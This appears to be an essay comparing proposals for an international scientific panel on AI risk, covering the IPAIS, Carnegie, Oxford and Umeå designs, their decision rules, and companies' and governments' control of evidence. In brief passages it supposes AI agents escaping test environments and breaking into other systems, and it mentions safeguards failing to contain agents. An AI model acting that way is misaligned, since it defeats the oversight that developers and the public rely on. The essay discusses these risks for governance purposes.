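| Carnegie: UN report | Scientists and governments together | Negotiation, as at the IPCC | Every few years | Partly through the independent report |
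| Carnegie: independent report | Academics | No rule | At least yearly | Trusted intermediaries pass it on |
| Oxford | Experts, unless 27 of 40 governments vote for a change | All credible views in the text, plus governments' footnotes | Yearly, with working-group reports in between | Companies advise the experts and fill a few seats |
| Umeå | The UN AI panel's 40 experts | A published threshold and competing views | As now | The panel publishes what it receives |

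### Researchers, governments or both

Suleyman and Schmidt wanted "computer scientists and researchers rather than political appointees or diplomats" to run IPAIS. They named the IPCC as their model but left out its member governments, which are its most distinctive feature. They also expected the panel to avoid conflicts of interest because it would do no research and propose no policy. That seems too optimistic, because an expert who only summarises research can still own shares in a company the research concerns.

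Suleyman and colleagues left the panel's governance and funding for later discussion, so nobody knows what IPAIS would have done when its members disagreed.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, published after the Bletchley summit, rejected the whole idea and described the IPCC's reports as "supposedly authoritative". A sceptic might worry that an official panel would turn a young field's guesses into grounds for regulation. Suleyman and Schmidt, by contrast, thought lawmakers might over-regulate because they didn't understand AI, and proposed the panel to inform them first.

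A more serious objection is that executives helped to design a panel that would assess their own companies, and gave it no power to demand anything from those companies. The executives could reply that no international body had such a power in 2023, so a panel that companies distrusted would have learned even less. METR could study the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI chose to cooperate, which supports this reply up to a point, but a company can withdraw voluntary cooperation.

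Pouget and colleagues doubted that any single body could do everything governments wanted. Involving many countries makes a report slower, covering many subjects makes it less coherent, and relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out the newest evidence. They therefore proposed that the UN work with governments on a broad report about benefits and risks, over a cycle of several years. A separate group of academics would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions it covered. Without governments involved, the academics could also write forecasts and scenarios, which governments might dispute.

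The yearly report would need a permanent host, and each of the three candidates had a weakness. The network of national AI safety institutes had the technical knowledge but few members. The OECD had long experience producing yearly reports but was seen as a club of rich countries. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from many countries, was more independent and inclusive but often depended on funding for individual projects.

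Governments did almost the reverse of what the Carnegie paper advised for the UN. They set up a panel of independent scientists with a broad remit, although the paper had warned that this might dilute the content on risk without gaining much political support. The warning about dilution seems mistaken so far, since critics complain that the UN AI panel gives catastrophic risk too much attention. The warning about political support looks better founded, because the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The world now has two AI assessments controlled by independent scientists and none approved by governments.

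If two reports contradict each other, a government could quote whichever it prefers. Pouget and her co-authors suggested formal agreements, joint events and shared experts to keep the two teams in touch, but warned against pressure to make their findings match. A conclusion is also more convincing when two teams reach it separately. That benefit shrinks when the teams share people, and Yoshua Bengio now chairs one assessment and co-chairs the other.

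### The Oxford design, step by step

Morse and colleagues wrote while governments were still negotiating the UN AI panel, and tried to give governments real influence without giving any of them a veto. Their yearly report would go through seven steps:

1. The General Assembly elects 40 governments to an Advisory Council for three years. Each region could have three or four seats, with the rest open to all and an informal understanding that leading AI countries will be members.
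2. The Secretary-General proposes 15 to 20 scientists for an Expert Committee, and the council approves them. Nobody who currently works for a government or company, or earns large consulting fees from one, can join.
3. The committee appoints four working groups, each with 15 to 20 outside specialists. They study AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on society, access to it, and its use for development.
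4. Each group publishes a draft report as soon as its members approve it, followed by an update six months later. It can also publish short reports on urgent subjects.
5. The committee combines the groups' findings into a draft annual report, which it settles by consensus. It consults a council of companies and a council of civil society groups, and either can add a footnote if all its members agree.
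6. The governments on the Advisory Council review the draft. Any of them can add a footnote of dissent, but changing the wording takes a two-thirds majority, which is 27 votes. The council then tries to approve the report by consensus and, if that fails, needs 27 votes.
7. The panel releases the report in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

In the sixth step of the Oxford design, a disputed sentence stays unless 27 governments agree on something else, whereas the IPCC usually drops a sentence if governments can't agree on it. Under the Oxford rule, the handful of countries that had the income-group graphs removed in Berlin could only have added footnotes. Morse and colleagues compare these footnotes to the reservations that a state can attach when it joins a treaty. They chose a vote over consensus mainly because a yearly report leaves too little time to get every government to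 agree.

But 27 governments could rewrite a finding that all the experts support. The bloc of 134 developing countries that Oweke once represented makes up about 70% of the UN's 193 members. On a council that mirrored the UN's membership, it would hold about 28 seats, one more than it would need to rewrite a finding. Its members often disagree, as they did over the IPCC's timetable, so this may rarely matter. The fourth step is a better defence, because the working groups publish their drafts first and anyone could compare them with the final report to see what governments had changed.

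Governments that lose a vote may also feel no responsibility for the report. Oweke warns that panels lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. A report that the United States and China had both voted against would have little political influence, though under a consensus rule their objections might have prevented it from being published.

The design also requires consensus among the 15 to 20 scientists on the Expert Committee, although governments vote. This could cause deadlock, which Morse and colleagues hope to prevent with a norm that the text includes "all credible positions". Somebody would still have to decide which positions are credible, and a single member could block consensus by disputing that decision.

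### Forty members and one sentence

Suppose 40 experts consider the sentence "current safeguards cannot reliably control the most capable AI agents", and 28 accept it, 8 want to qualify it, and 4 reject it.

| Rule | What the panel publishes | What readers don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | "Current safeguards may not be sufficient for every AI agent", or nothing | That 28 members wanted to say much more |
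| Two-thirds vote | The original sentence | That 12 members didn't accept it |
| Chair's decision with dissent notes | Probably the original sentence, with notes from the eight and the four | How sure the 28 are |
| Elicitation | Forty probabilities and a combined estimate | Whether the panel would endorse the sentence |

If the panel must be unanimous, the four who reject the sentence largely decide what the report says on the point, because the other 36 must either agree to wording those four will accept or say nothing about it.

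The two-thirds rule requires 27 votes, so the sentence passes with 28 but would fail if two of its supporters changed their minds. A qualified sentence might get more votes, because the eight would vote for it and many of the 28 could accept it. If the panel voted on the qualified version first, it might never vote on the original. Whoever sets the order of votes could therefore decide which sentence governments read. Governments could not tell from either sentence alone how close the vote was.

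A chair could publish the original sentence with two notes. One might read: "Eight members think this is true of agents connected to the internet, but not of agents in isolated systems." The other might read: "Four members think known security methods would be enough if companies used them properly." Readers would then know that the four dispute the cause of the failures, not whether they happened. But a chair who agreed with the four could publish their view as the main text and put the views of the other 36 members in a footnote.

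The organisers of an elicitation can't use the sentence as it stands, because "reliably" has no fixed meaning. Two members might both expect one serious failure in every 10,000 tasks but disagree on whether that is reliable. The organisers would have to ask about an outcome that can be checked, such as how likely it is that an agent from a leading developer will escape a test environment and break into another organisation's systems within a year.

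Suppose the four who rejected the sentence answer 10% and the eight who wanted to qualify it answer 40%. Of the 28 who accepted it, ten answer 60% and eighteen answer 90%. The median is 60%, but the spread is more useful because it shows, as none of the other rules would have, that the majority is split between eighteen people who expect a break-in and ten who think it only somewhat more likely than not.

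A panel could combine these methods by voting on the sentence, printing the result as "28 of 40 members", attaching the notes and publishing the probabilities in an appendix. Collecting the answers would take some extra time.

### Changing the panel that exists

The five proposals from Umeå leave the text with the UN AI panel's members and try to make their work easier to check. Tucker and colleagues think the panel could adopt the first three by itself:

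- publish its method, including what counts as consensus and how it treats minority views;
- publish summaries of its meetings, the evidence it receives and its answers to reviewers;
- present competing views where members disagree, and use calibrated language.

The other two proposals depend on governments and the UN Secretariat. One would require every member to declare their interests publicly and the panel to disclose the size and conditions of donations. A standing committee would decide when a member must stay out of a discussion. The other would combine pooled funding with a firewall between the scientists and their secretariat, which sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, an office with its own policy goals.

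The proposal on interests soon looked more urgent. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses.

If the panel publishes records of its discussions, scientists may keep tentative doubts to themselves. It could instead publish short summaries without names after the report is out, which would protect candour and avoid delaying the text. The most useful and quickest change is for the panel to state its threshold for consensus, which it could do in a sentence.

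The Umeå group had earlier proposed a panel with much more work to do. Its *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) proposed 35 to 50 experts who would write annual reports, rapid briefings, safety audits and quarterly guides to good practice. The panel would also recommend policies and settle disputes over matters such as algorithmic discrimination. Experts with other jobs could hardly have done all this, and a company that had lost a dispute before the panel would have had reason to call the panel's next assessment biased.

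The UN University's recommendations are more general. In December 2025, Velasco and colleagues advised panels to stay independent and avoid prescribing policy while remaining useful to decision-makers. They also advised panels to draw on social science, local knowledge and companies without creating conflicts of interest, and to find new ways to handle the growing volume of research. This advice is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't specify who decides when experts differ. Its generality does leave a new panel free to experiment.

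Their most practical suggestion is to combine full reports with short evaluations of single questions, as the UN AI panel now does. They point to a group of 15 to 20 marine experts whom UN agencies can convene quickly when a new threat appears, such as plastic in the oceans. Lucia Velasco approves of the panel's independence, but she isn't an outsider, because she heads AI policy at the office that houses its secretariat.

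### Evidence that companies hold

Researchers who want to know how often a frontier AI system breaks its safety instructions often depend on the company that built it, whereas climate scientists can measure air temperature without an oil company's help. The AI company has the test results for unreleased models, records of how people use its products, and details of failures that outsiders never noticed. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Trager, 2024) describes the shortage of scientific research on advanced AI as a serious challenge for any commission on the subject. A better decision rule would not make up for a panel's lack of evidence to assess.

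IPAIS would have tried to win companies' trust by protecting their intellectual property, so that they would share information "at a high level of detail". If companies refused, it would have collected whatever information was public. Confidentiality might well have produced more data, but readers couldn't have checked conclusions based on data they couldn't see.

Pouget and colleagues proposed that companies share information with scientists through trusted intermediaries. A national AI safety institute, for instance, could collect test results and figures on how people use AI, then combine and anonymise them before publication. Governments could encourage honesty by requiring companies to report and protecting those that do from some of the legal consequences. This is the most carefully considered of the proposals, but anonymity would be difficult. If only a few companies can build the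 most capable systems, an expert may recognise a company from its results alone.

The Oxford design would allow up to three members of each working group to have ties to industry, and its council of companies would meet the Expert Committee at least three times a year. The design keeps company employees off the committee, which protects its independence fairly well. But it doesn't require companies to share data at these meetings, so their representatives could offer only opinions.

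Outside researchers could also test AI systems directly. Trager describes an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. Unlike an assessment panel, the project would do new research on reducing risks, and a panel could use its results.

In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and keep a registry of serious security incidents that would eventually become public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The registry would make evidence of such incidents much harder to withhold. Their letter doesn't describe an assessment panel, but a panel could use the registry without asking each company for help.

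There are good precedents for an AI incident registry. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, pointed out in the panel's September press release that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity all learned to manage risk partly by reporting incidents. A registry would still miss failures that nobody noticed and worrying results from tests in which nothing went wrong.

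Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He thinks the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures, not signs of existential danger. A registry would help test his view, because if he is right, incidents should become rarer as companies improve their security. Bengio, who tells journalists that the UN AI panel mustn't recommend policies, recommended one under his own name by signing the letter. He is entitled to do so, but governments that oppose the letter may trust the panel less.

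### Two countries

The United States and China host nearly all the leading AI developers, so they can cut off access to evidence as well as object to findings. No two governments could withhold the evidence of global temperatures. The United States runs important climate satellites, but other countries have satellites and weather stations too.

American access rules have already affected outside testing. CNA reports that the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only in October 2026. The institute helps run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. In June that year, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. Any outside researchers studying those models presumably had to wait.

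The Oxford design deals best with the two countries' power over the text. It encourages both to join the council, where they would have two of the 40 votes. But the other 38 governments can't obtain an American company's test results by voting for it, and an outvoted government might restrict access in response.

Pouget and colleagues treated the participation of the countries that build advanced AI as an absolute minimum for any host of the independent report. They found no host that easily met this condition. The safety institutes came from a small group of friendly countries, and the OECD was unlikely to accept China as an equal partner. The International Science Council would be easier for China to work with, but might have less leverage over companies. Splitting the work into two reports doesn't remove the problem, because governments would have most influence over the broad UN report,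 while the independent one would have the greatest need for data that the US and Chinese governments control.

Governments could also assess risks at home and send the results to the UN, as they already do for nuclear safety and epidemics. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who also worked on the UN University's recommendations, includes this option in *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, published by The Global Observatory. This approach would make good use of national institutes. She warns that national reports can be late, incomplete or hard to compare, and for frontier AI the two most important reports would come from the governments with the most to protect.

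IPAIS and the Umeå proposals do less to stop a country that hosts AI developers from withholding evidence. Pooled funding stops a donor from steering a report, but a host country can withhold evidence even if it doesn't fund the panel.

The most recent call for action came at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, where the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The summit's declaration is a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

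Countries without leading developers still have some leverage because they buy the products. In a video message to the summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept a set of security principles before selling in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A large market such as the European Union could likewise require companies to share their safety test results with an international panel before selling there. None of the designs for a panel includes such a condition.
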